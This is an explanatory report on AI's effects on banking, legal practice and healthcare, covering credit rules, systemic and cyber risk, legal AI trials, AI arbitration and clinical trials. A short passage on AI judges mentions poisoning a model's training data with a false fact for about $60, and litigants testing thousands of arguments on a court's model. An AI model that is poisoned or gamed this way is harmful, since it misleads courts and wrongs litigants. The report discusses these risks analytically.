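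Regulators' guidance on model risk, the best-known American obstacle to AI in banks, now has no specific provisions for the newest kind of AI. Bold banks may take this as room to experiment, while cautious ones may wait because other banking laws still apply and nobody has told them what good practice is. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) argues that bankers must settle most questions about AI agents on their own.

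The duty to explain a refusal is much firmer. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons, and citing a low score is not enough. A traditional scorecard makes this easy. Suppose an applicant needs 640 points and gets 600. She scores 45 points below the average applicant for her high card balances and 20 below for her short credit history, so the lender gives her those two reasons. An agent that reads her whole file doesn't produce a points breakdown. It can write a convincing explanation, but one that may not match what drove the decision. Banks can avoid the problem by using AI to collect and check the documents while a scorecard makes the decision. In the EU, the AI Act adds duties for credit scoring.

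Old computer systems also slow adoption. Many banks keep their central records on programs written decades ago, often in COBOL, a language from 1959. Venkatakrishnan says a bank must modernise this infrastructure before it can benefit from AI. This may get easier as coding agents improve, and Vals AI already tests models on converting COBOL programs. But a bank still has to move millions of accounts without losing a payment, and will want to run the old and new systems side by side for a time.

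If an agent makes a costly mistake, the customer will hold the bank responsible, even if another company built the agent. A report by Gallagher Re and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cited in American Banker, found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard insurance leaves significant gaps. There were very few such lawsuits in 2021, so the percentage overstates the problem. The insurance gap matters more, because a bank that can't insure against an agent's errors has to set aside its own money or keep a person in charge.

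### What AGI could change

AGI would help banks most where the main obstacle is that current AI isn't capable enough. It could build a reliable valuation, investigate a money-laundering alert from start to finish, and handle the customers Klarna's assistant couldn't. If AGI prepared every case for a compliance team of 100, and a person could review each one in a fifth of the time a case takes now, 20 people could do the same work. The bank might cut the other 80 jobs, or keep some of them to investigate cases it now ignores.

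AGI would have less effect on the price of a mortgage than on the price of a small loan. If a lender spends £1,000 on underwriting a £250,000 mortgage and recovers it over five years, that comes to £200 a year, or 0.08% of the loan. Even free underwriting would barely move the interest rate, which depends far more on the lender's cost of funds and the risk of default. On a £1,000 loan that costs £50 to process, free processing would save 5% of the loan, so small borrowers have more to gain. Cheaper and easier small loans would therefore be an earlier sign of a changed sector than cheaper mortgages.

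Customers could also use AGI agents to move their savings every day to whichever bank paid the most, which would force banks to offer better rates. The same agents could withdraw a bank's deposits within hours of a bad rumour, much faster than customers who have to notice the news and act on it themselves.

Authority to make decisions would probably change last, because a person still has to answer to customers, courts and regulators. If AGI arrives in 2029, large banks could plausibly have far fewer analysts, programmers and call-centre staff by December 2031. They are much less likely to be making large loans without a person taking responsibility for them.

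### Many firms, one model

AI could cause a financial crisis even without AGI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the G20 countries, has warned about reliance on a few AI suppliers. It said the danger depends on how critical a supplier is, how concentrated the market is, and how easily a bank could switch (FSB, October 2025). If hundreds of banks use one supplier for fraud checks, a failure at that supplier could stop payments at all of them on the same day.

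The FSB also lists "market correlations", meaning that firms' trades move together. Suppose 20 funds hold the same bonds when bad news arrives. If they use different models, 11 might sell £100 million each and nine might buy £100 million each, for a net sale of £200 million. If all 20 use the same model and it recommends selling £100 million each, the net sale is £2 billion and there are fewer buyers. The price falls further, which may lead the model to recommend selling more.

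Borrowing makes this worse. Suppose each fund now has £900 million of bonds, bought with £720 million of borrowed money and £180 million of its own, and its lenders let it hold £5 of bonds for every £1 of its own money. A 2% fall in price costs the fund £18 million and leaves it with £162 million of its own. It can then hold only £810 million of bonds, but it has £882 million, so it must sell another £72 million. The 20 funds have to sell £1.44 billion more in total, regardless of their models' output, and this pushes the price down again.

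Human traders also copy one another, and funds with similar computer-driven strategies suffered sudden losses together in August 2007. Shared AI models could make this more common, although two funds may get opposite advice from the same model if they give it different data and instructions. Regulators don't yet know how similar firms' systems are. They were still at an early stage of tracking such risks in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025). Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, has since told the G20 that borrowing by investors is interacting with high valuations and market concentration. He singled out the growing investments that AI companies and large technology firms make in each other, according to Roland's *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*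 (2026). A fall in AI shares could therefore start a sell-off that AI models may amplify.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the threat of cyberattack

AI's ability to break into computer systems has alarmed financial authorities more than any other danger it poses. On 7 April 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to an urgent private meeting. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the meeting was about Claude Mythos Preview, a newly announced Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious software flaws.

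Many banks use the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can try it against all of them, while each bank has to test and install the repair separately. Repairs take longer on old systems because a hasty one could interrupt payments. A capable model helps attackers find and exploit flaws faster. It can also help defenders find them first, provided they get access to the model before attackers do.

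The Bank of Canada met Canada's main banks that same week, and a White House adviser said that Anthropic had agreed to delay the public release while officials studied the model, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026) reports that Wall Street banks began testing Mythos internally. At the International Monetary Fund's spring meetings, Bailey called the model "a very serious challenge for all of us", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

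Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reported that a group convened by the Bank of England concluded on 22 April that British finance was "prepared" for the new models. The group met barely two weeks after the American meeting and was partly judging its own members, so its conclusion is weak reassurance. In May, S&P Global (2026) reported that Mythos was forcing banks to strengthen their defences.

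International rules have moved more slowly. The FSB's *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies* announces 12 finalised "sound practices" for using AI. When the FSB consulted on them in June, it said it had not developed them to deal with frontier models, though some would help. They are not meant as an international standard either (Orrick, 2026). In his letter to the G20 on 31 August, Bailey asked authorities to support the safe release of new models, and banks to make sure that they and their most important suppliers can recover from an attack (FSB, 2026). Recovery matters more as models improve, because a bank that once had weeks to repair a newly discovered flaw may have only hours.

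## What has AI changed in legal practice and courts, and what would AGI change next?

Law firms may give their lawyers almost any AI tool, as long as a lawyer takes responsibility for the result. Courts have less freedom because a judge's power to decide a case comes from the law. Many American states also make it a crime to practise law without a licence, which can restrict AI tools that advise the public. What AI can change next therefore depends on whether it is helping a lawyer, deciding a case or advising someone who has no lawyer.

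### Trials and tests of lawyers' work

The most careful evidence comes from randomised trials with law students. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first, in which GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer kinds of tool. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model. Vincent AI uses retrieval-augmented generation, meaning that it first searches a library of legal sources and then gives what it finds to a language model. The trial's 127 students came from two universities, and its six tasks included a client email, a legal memo and a contract. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine, each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview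 and two with Vincent AI, in random combinations.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the results from the preprint:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality, on four of the six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 11 | 3 |

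In the published version, productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five tasks. Productivity here means quality per hour, so a student whose memo is 20% better and takes 25% less time is 60% more productive (1.2 / 0.75 = 1.6).

The students' work became clearer and better organised, but the evidence that it became more accurate was only mixed. Neither tool improved the contract, a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI and the owner of Vincent AI let the students use their products free but did not fund the trial. Both tools are now two years old, so current ones may well do better.

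A later trial suggests that experienced lawyers may gain less from AI than students. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes the trial, which involved about 100 students. Those who used AI to pull together legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better, and they also did better on the next task, which everyone completed without AI. But when all the students used AI to revise their memos, weak drafts often improved and some strong ones got worse.

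Vals AI, which also ran the finance tests, compared four legal AI products with lawyers in its *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February 2025. Law firms contributed questions and documents, and each product took on some or all of seven tasks. Lawyers from Cognia, an outsourcing company, did the same work, and Vals AI's software graded the answers blind, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025). Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that the product from Harvey, a legal AI company, beat the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about them. The lawyers were better at editing contracts and at research in company filings. In general, AI did better than the lawyers on easy cases but worse on those that needed complex reasoning.

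By October 2025, AI had overtaken lawyers at basic legal research. In Vals AI's follow-up *VLAIR* study, three legal products and ChatGPT all beat the lawyers on 200 questions about US law. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) notes that the four AI products scored within four points of each other, so the specialist products had little advantage over ChatGPT. But Mondaq's *Human vs Machine vs Legal Machine* points out that most questions seem to have had a single answer that a person could find in under an hour. The three largest legal research companies are also missing from the results, one of them because it withdrew shortly before publication.

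Newer tests measure whether an agent can finish a whole piece of work. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives an agent files and a list of criteria, and the agent passes only if its work meets all of them. Gemini 4 Argon, the best model in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) as of 19 November, passed 27% of the tasks, taking 29 minutes and costing $10.55 per task. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) puts the best pass rate in May at about 7%.

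The low pass rate conceals a lot of correct work. Zhang and colleagues cite an independent run of Harvey's benchmark in which the best general model met about 83% of the individual criteria. If a task has *n* criteria, and a model meets each one with probability *p* independently of the others, its chance of passing is

P = pⁿ

If a task has ten criteria and a model meets each one 83% of the time, it would meet all ten about 16% of the time. At 95% it would meet all ten about 60% of the time, and at 99% about 90%. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster, but they show how a small gain in accuracy could make AI much more useful to a law firm. Until then, a lawyer who doesn't know which sixth of the work is wrong has to check all of it.

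AI does worst on long cases. No model has completed any of the 50 cases in LegalReasonBench, a test by Zhang and colleagues. They all work for micro1, which produced the test, but Harvey's benchmark also suggests that AI is still unreliable on complex work. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) cautions that studies of legal AI appear slowly, measure different tasks and describe tools that soon change.

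### Invented citations

A language model can produce a convincing name and citation for a case that never existed. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, lists court decisions about such fabrications in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. According to Vaquill (2026), it contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the number at 129 around May 2025, so the database has grown about 17-fold in 17 months.

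The database is mostly limited to cases where a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it misses fakes that nobody noticed. Its case count also rises as more people use AI and as judges get better at spotting fakes, so it can't show whether AI tools are becoming more or less likely to invent a case.

Courts have responded to errors in AI-assisted filings with fines, compulsory training and new rules. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite fake citations because they were right about the law. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one state changed its court rules to require filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they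 cite exist and are cited accurately.

Specialist tools reduce the problem but don't remove it. According to UNC Law Library, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2025) found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research products that look up real sources. These products may find a real case but misstate what the judge decided. Ordinary software can check whether a case exists, so courts could largely eliminate invented cases without AGI. But checking whether a real case supports the argument requires a person or a much more reliable AI to read it.

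### Fees, hours and junior lawyers

Hourly billing gives law firms a reason to be wary of AI. A ten-hour contract review at $400 an hour brings in $4,000. If AI halves the time, the bill falls to $2,000 unless the firm raises its rate. With a fixed fee of $4,000, the firm would keep the saving until a competitor offered a lower price.

So far, the largest firms have become more expensive. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 largest US firms grew by 13% in 2025. In a sample of 50 of these firms, billable hours rose only 0.1%, while hourly rates across the group rose about 9%. Midsize firms, which charge less, had about 5% more billable hours in the second half of the year.

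One possible explanation is that clients are sending routine work to cheaper firms. Suppose a firm bills 100 routine hours at $700 and 100 difficult hours at $1,300, an average of $1,000. If it loses 30 routine hours and gains 30 difficult ones, its average rises 9% to $1,090, although total hours and both prices are unchanged. The clients who stay may also be less sensitive to price, which lets the firm charge them more. AI could speed up the move of routine work by making cheaper firms more capable, but the move began before generative AI, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know how much AI has contributed.

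Employment data show no sharp change either. The share of privately employed lawyers working outside law firms was 28.7% in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. That share should grow if AI lets companies do their own legal work. Law firms employed about 4% more lawyers in 2024 than they would have on their earlier trend, down from nearly 9% more in 2021.

As in banking, junior hiring could easily fall without much effect on these totals. If new graduates make up 5% of a firm's lawyers and the firm hires a fifth fewer, its headcount is only 1% lower after a year. Juniors are the most exposed because they do much of the document review and first drafting, which AI does best. The number of junior lawyers hired each year would therefore show a change sooner than total employment. These figures show nothing like the automation Suleyman expects by August 2027, but the employment data end in 2024, before agents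 could do much legal work.

### How far AI has entered judging

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. On 3 November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, without a hearing. Both sides must agree to use it. American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the process:

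1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises each side's case, and the parties confirm that the summary is accurate.
3. The AI analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues the award.

The second step is a sensible safeguard, because the parties know their own case better than any reviewer does. The association, which sells the system, estimates that it cuts costs by at least 35% and time by 20–25%. Even that time saving is modest for a system that can read a file in minutes, presumably because people still have to prepare the evidence and review the draft.

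Public courts use AI more cautiously. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) describes a survey sent to 502 US federal judges, of whom 112 replied. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI* (2026) reports that 61.6% of respondents used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 5.4% used one daily. Judges who are interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, so the true figures could be lower. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* reports that one in three respondents permits or encourages AI in chambers, while 20% prohibit it.

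Official guidance leaves the decision with the judge. The first guidance in England and Wales, issued in December 2023, made judges personally responsible for anything produced in their name and advised against using chatbots for legal research or analysis. The US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases. Two federal judges acknowledged in 2025 that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors.

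### Must a judge be human?

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The task was to decide a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the former Yugoslavia. The four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, while legally irrelevant facts influenced the human judges more.

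University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* gives two opposite readings of this result. The judges may have been biased, or they may have wisely seen that following precedent strictly would be unjust. One simulated appeal can't settle which reading is right. It also can't show that AI would be a good judge, because a system can follow precedent consistently and still misunderstand the evidence.

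The main argument for human judges is accountability. A judge gives reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn the decision. A judge who takes bribes can lose the job and go to prison. An AI system that wrongly orders a family's eviction can't be punished, and the court and the developer may each blame the other. The system can write reasons, but they may not match how it reached its decision. Banks face the same problem when they use AI to refuse loans.

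AI judges could also be manipulated. At a panel reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, a speaker cited research by Google staff suggesting that someone could plant a false fact in a model's training data for as little as $60. A rich litigant could also test thousands of versions of an argument on the model the court uses and submit the one that won most often, which isn't possible with a human judge.

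Defenders of AI judging reply that many people don't get careful human judgment now. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studies debt cases in Los Angeles, where only 6% of defendants respond. When a defendant doesn't respond, the company claiming the money can ask for a default judgment. Court lawyers spend about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. The files average 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds per page.

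Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted the judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, such as a debt that was too old. Another 10% had defects that should have reduced the award, and 32% needed corrections before the judgment was granted. The court handles up to 30,000 of these requests a year, so at a 4% error rate it would order up to 1,200 people to pay when it should have refused the request.

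They then built an assistant that checks each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The trial was probably a hard test for the assistant, because the students had more time than court staff do. A person still made every decision, so the court could get these benefits while keeping people responsible.

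The argument for letting AI decide alone is strongest for small money disputes that depend on documents, provided either side can appeal to a person. If AI decided 10,000 small claims and the losers appealed in 10% of them, judges would hear 1,000 cases instead of 10,000. The argument is much weaker for prison, deportation or child custody, because a later appeal can't give back the lost time. Requiring a judge to sign each decision doesn't solve the problem, because a judge who signs 200 AI drafts a day is formally accountable but has no time to notice mistakes.

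### Help for people without a lawyer

About three-quarters of civil cases in American state courts involve at least one person who can't afford a lawyer, according to Worledge and colleagues. AI already seems to be helping some people bring their own cases. Zhang and colleagues found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022. It reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year.

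To account for other changes in the courts, they compared these cases with prisoners' cases in the same districts. The self-represented share rose by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 after allowing for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because about 90% of prisoners already represented themselves, which left little room for an increase. But the rise was largest where people have to write a long complaint, as in civil rights cases. There was no rise in California's small claims courts, which use a one-page form. This pattern fits AI use well, although nobody recorded which litigants used it.

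Zhang and colleagues explain the increase with a simple model. Someone has a claim worth *v*. A lawyer costs *p* and wins with probability π_L. Representing oneself takes effort worth *d* and wins with probability π_S, which is lower. Representing oneself is the best choice when

d / π_S ≤ v ≤ (p − d) / (π_L − π_S)

Suppose a lawyer costs $3,000 and wins 80% of the time, while a person without a lawyer puts in $1,000 worth of effort and wins 50% of the time. People then represent themselves for claims between $2,000 and about $6,700. If AI halves the effort, the range widens to between $1,000 and about $8,300. People would otherwise have dropped the added claims below $2,000 and hired lawyers for those above $6,700.

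The new claims also add to the courts' work. Between 2022 and 2025, self-represented cases, excluding those of prisoners, rose from about 22,000 to 41,000 in the districts studied. Zhang and colleagues mention evidence that courts dismiss AI-assisted complaints more often, so some of these people may have filed more quickly but still lost. Debt buyers can also use AI to file more cases, and if both sides file more while the number of judges stays the same, everyone will wait longer.

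AI could also help people with a public defender. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 public defence professionals, who saw the most potential in reviewing large amounts of digital evidence and the least in courtroom work and defence strategy. Cost, confidentiality and the poor quality of existing tools were limiting their use of AI.

### Who may sell legal help

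England and Wales have gone furthest in licensing AI legal services. In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms there, authorised Garfield.Law. The firm's AI assistant helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 by guiding them through the small claims process up to trial. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that named solicitors remain accountable for the firm's work. The assistant doesn't suggest case law, which avoids the most common kind of hallucination in court filings.

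In February 2026 the regulator authorised a second AI firm, LawFairy, which deals with immigration. Thomas (2026) wrote in *Future of law* in April that no other country had taken the same approach. Both firms work in narrow fields with fairly predictable steps, so their approval is limited evidence that regulators would license a general AI lawyer.

Giving legal advice doesn't require a licence in England and Wales, but conducting a court case for someone does. American rules are stricter. Every state bans the unauthorised practice of law, which usually includes advising a particular person on what to do. A website may explain what an eviction notice is, but a company that sells a tenant advice on which defence to use could break the law, even if the advice is good. General chatbots answer such questions every day, so the bans restrict businesses that sell legal services more than they restrict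 people looking for help.

A few states have loosened their rules. Since 2020, Utah has let companies seek permission to offer legal services in ways the usual rules forbid, including through software. This could in principle allow a service without a lawyer handling each case. In 2021, Arizona ended its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms, which helps investors build an AI firm around a few lawyers, though anyone practising law in those firms still needs a licence.

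### What could change by December 2031

| | Possible under present rules | Requires new law or court rules |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' work | AI does most research, review and drafting, and a lawyer takes responsibility | AI represents a client in court by itself |
| Judging | AI drafts arbitration awards and checks court files, and a person decides | AI issues binding court judgments by itself |
| Access | AI helps people prepare their own cases, and licensed firms sell AI services | Companies without lawyers sell AI legal advice in most US states |

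Lawyers' work could change quickly if AGI arrives by 2029, because no regulator has to approve a law firm's software. A firm that could trust AI with long cases would need far fewer juniors and could offer fixed prices well below its competitors' hourly bills. Clients would still have to allow AI on their most sensitive cases, and some currently forbid it.

A more capable AI would still need legal authority to decide cases. The US Constitution gives federal judicial power to judges who hold office for life unless Congress removes them, so AI could advise those judges but probably could not replace them without an amendment. Small claims would be easier to hand over to AI, because a legislature could let it decide them subject to appeal. The legislature would have to pass the law by about 2029 to leave time for a pilot, legal challenges and a measurable fall in waiting times before the end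 of 2031.

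## What has AI changed in healthcare, and what would AGI change next?

Doctors already use AI to write notes, read scans and check diagnoses, and Utah is testing an AI system that renews prescriptions. The benefit to people's health is much less clear. Most published results come from written tests, which are quick and cheap to run. Trials that follow real patients take years, and their results have been more modest.

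### Test questions

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well a model answers health questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped the company create 5,000 realistic conversations. The doctors also wrote the marking criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. If the user describes chest pain, for example, one criterion might reward advice to call an ambulance. GPT-4.1, a language model, marks the answers.

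OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the latest scores, out of 100:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (the most difficult conversations) | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (only criteria that several doctors agreed on) | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, because a long answer has more chances to meet the criteria. On HealthBench Professional, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers scored 68.2 and averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost about 3.5 points.

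OpenAI thinks HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", beyond which a higher score no longer means much. *InclusionMed* (2026), an outside comparison of 22 current models, reached a similar conclusion. It left HealthBench out of its ranking because the models' scores on it barely differed, and dropped three tests of medical knowledge because scores were already so high.

The same researchers found that models explain medicine better than they make medical decisions. On HealthBench Professional, the ten best models had a median score of 69.1 for communicating with patients but 55.5 for clinical decisions. They were also weaker at planning treatment (53.0) than at assessing and diagnosing patients (59.1). A good overall score can therefore hide weakness in the decisions that affect patients most.

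### Simulated cases

A written question usually contains the facts needed to answer it, but a doctor has to find them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested this skill in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, using 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests, each of which adds to the total cost, until ready to name a disease. One language model holds the case file and reveals only the information requested, while another grades the diagnosis.

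The researchers, who include Mustafa Suleyman, work for Microsoft. Their system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth watches the cost, and a fifth checks for mistakes. In one case, a patient being treated for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, without the panel, attributed the illness to an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, and solved the case for $795.

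At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO diagnosed 85.5% of the cases correctly, at an average cost of $7,184. A cheaper setting diagnosed 79.9% correctly for about $2,400. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 19.9% correct, at a cost of $2,963.

Those doctors were all generalists, who would normally refer patients like these to a specialist. They could not use search engines, AI or other online medical sources, and they had no colleagues to consult. Nori and colleagues had a good reason to ban searching, since the answers are published online. But the result shows only that AI beats a generalist working alone on exceptionally hard cases, not that it beats a hospital.

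None of the patients was healthy either, so the researchers couldn't measure false alarms. Suppose a disease affects one in 1,000 of a clinic's patients, and an AI system detects 95% of cases but wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the other patients. Among 10,000 patients, it would find nine or ten real cases and raise about 500 false alarms, each of which could lead to unnecessary tests.

Other simulations test whether an agent can both make a plan and carry it out. *PhysicianBench* (2026) gives agents 100 tasks inside a copy of a hospital record system, such as following up an abnormal laboratory result. An agent passes a task only if it meets every checkpoint. The figures in *InclusionMed* imply that the ten best models met about 86% of the checkpoints. As with legal agents, a high score on single checkpoints leaves many tasks unfinished. At that rate, an agent would pass only about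 35% of tasks that each had seven independent checkpoints (0.86⁷).

### When the public uses a chatbot

People describe their symptoms less clearly than test questions do. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a study by Bean and colleagues, the largest so far of how the public uses language models for medical decisions. About 1,300 people in the UK were given a medical scenario and asked to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as calling a doctor. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used any other resource they liked, such as an internet search.

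Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* compares these people with the chatbots working alone:

| | Chatbots alone | People using chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 95% | Under 35% |
| Chose the right action | 56% | About 44% |

People who used chatbots did no better than the control group, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Poor communication explains most of the gap in identifying conditions, but less of the problem with choosing an action, because the chatbots often got that wrong on their own.

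The chatbots in the study included GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. In the company's own comparison, doctors rated replies from its newer GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access. But that comparison measured the quality of the replies, whereas Bean and colleagues measured what people did after reading a chatbot's reply. Repeating their study with a current model would be a much better test of whether the problem remains.

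AGI should close much of this gap. Good doctors get the facts they need from confused or frightened patients by asking the right questions, and an AI system that matched them would have to do the same.

### Trials in working clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most clinicians are clinical officers with three years of training and a supervised internship. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check their notes during each visit. A green mark means no concerns, yellow offers optional advice, and red requires the clinician to read a warning before continuing.

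*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI tool. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. The researchers came from Penda and OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. The reviewers never saw the patients, so if the tool improved the notes, it could have made care look better than it was.

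A stronger trial at the same clinics then examined patients' health. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit to patients, although clinicians using AI produced better notes and treatment plans.

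One reason may be that clinicians often didn't act on the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% safe or mostly safe. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified.

The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit, because most patients in primary care recover anyway. A common rule for the number of patients needed in each group is

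n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

where *p* is the average failure rate and δ is the difference that researchers want to detect. To detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, each group needs about 75,000 patients. To detect a fall from 2% to 1%, it needs only about 2,400. Agweyu and colleagues can therefore say that a large benefit is unlikely, but not that there is none. If AGI were dramatically better than today's tools, a fairly small trial could show it.

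Researchers can choose an outcome that responds faster, but *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that changes in death rates, which matter most to patients, are hard to attribute to AI because many other things affect them. Better notes are easier to attribute to AI but matter less.

To try to avoid the problem, researchers in Nigeria had doctors at two clinics examine the same patients as the health workers who used AI, and ran laboratory tests for common conditions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that the health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after AI feedback. This shows that AI can strongly influence treatment, though the new prescriptions weren't necessarily better.

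The clearest gains in efficiency come from China. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals. A chatbot called PreA interviewed patients before their appointment and gave the specialist a report. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used it alone and 4.41 minutes for those who didn't use it. The specialists spent only about 11 seconds longer reading the report, and the trial detected no change in their clinical decisions.

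Doctors in the trial also saw 15% more patients per shift than similar colleagues outside it, but this evidence is weaker because doctors weren't randomly assigned to those two groups. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the PreA chatbot, which increased their total time. Saving doctors' time this way is worthwhile where specialists are scarce.

### Breast screening

The MASAI trial is the best evidence that AI can safely take over part of a medical task. In Sweden, where the trial took place, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and highlighted suspicious areas. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 105,915 women took part.

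*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) counted interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds and include those that radiologists missed. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* calls this a 12% reduction, but the difference between about 82 women and 93 could easily be due to chance.

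The trial shows that AI-supported screening was no worse by this measure. Screening with AI also found more cancers without more false alarms, and it needed fewer readings (44% fewer in an earlier analysis). The software is a specialised image reader, so health services can have these benefits without AGI.

### Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah

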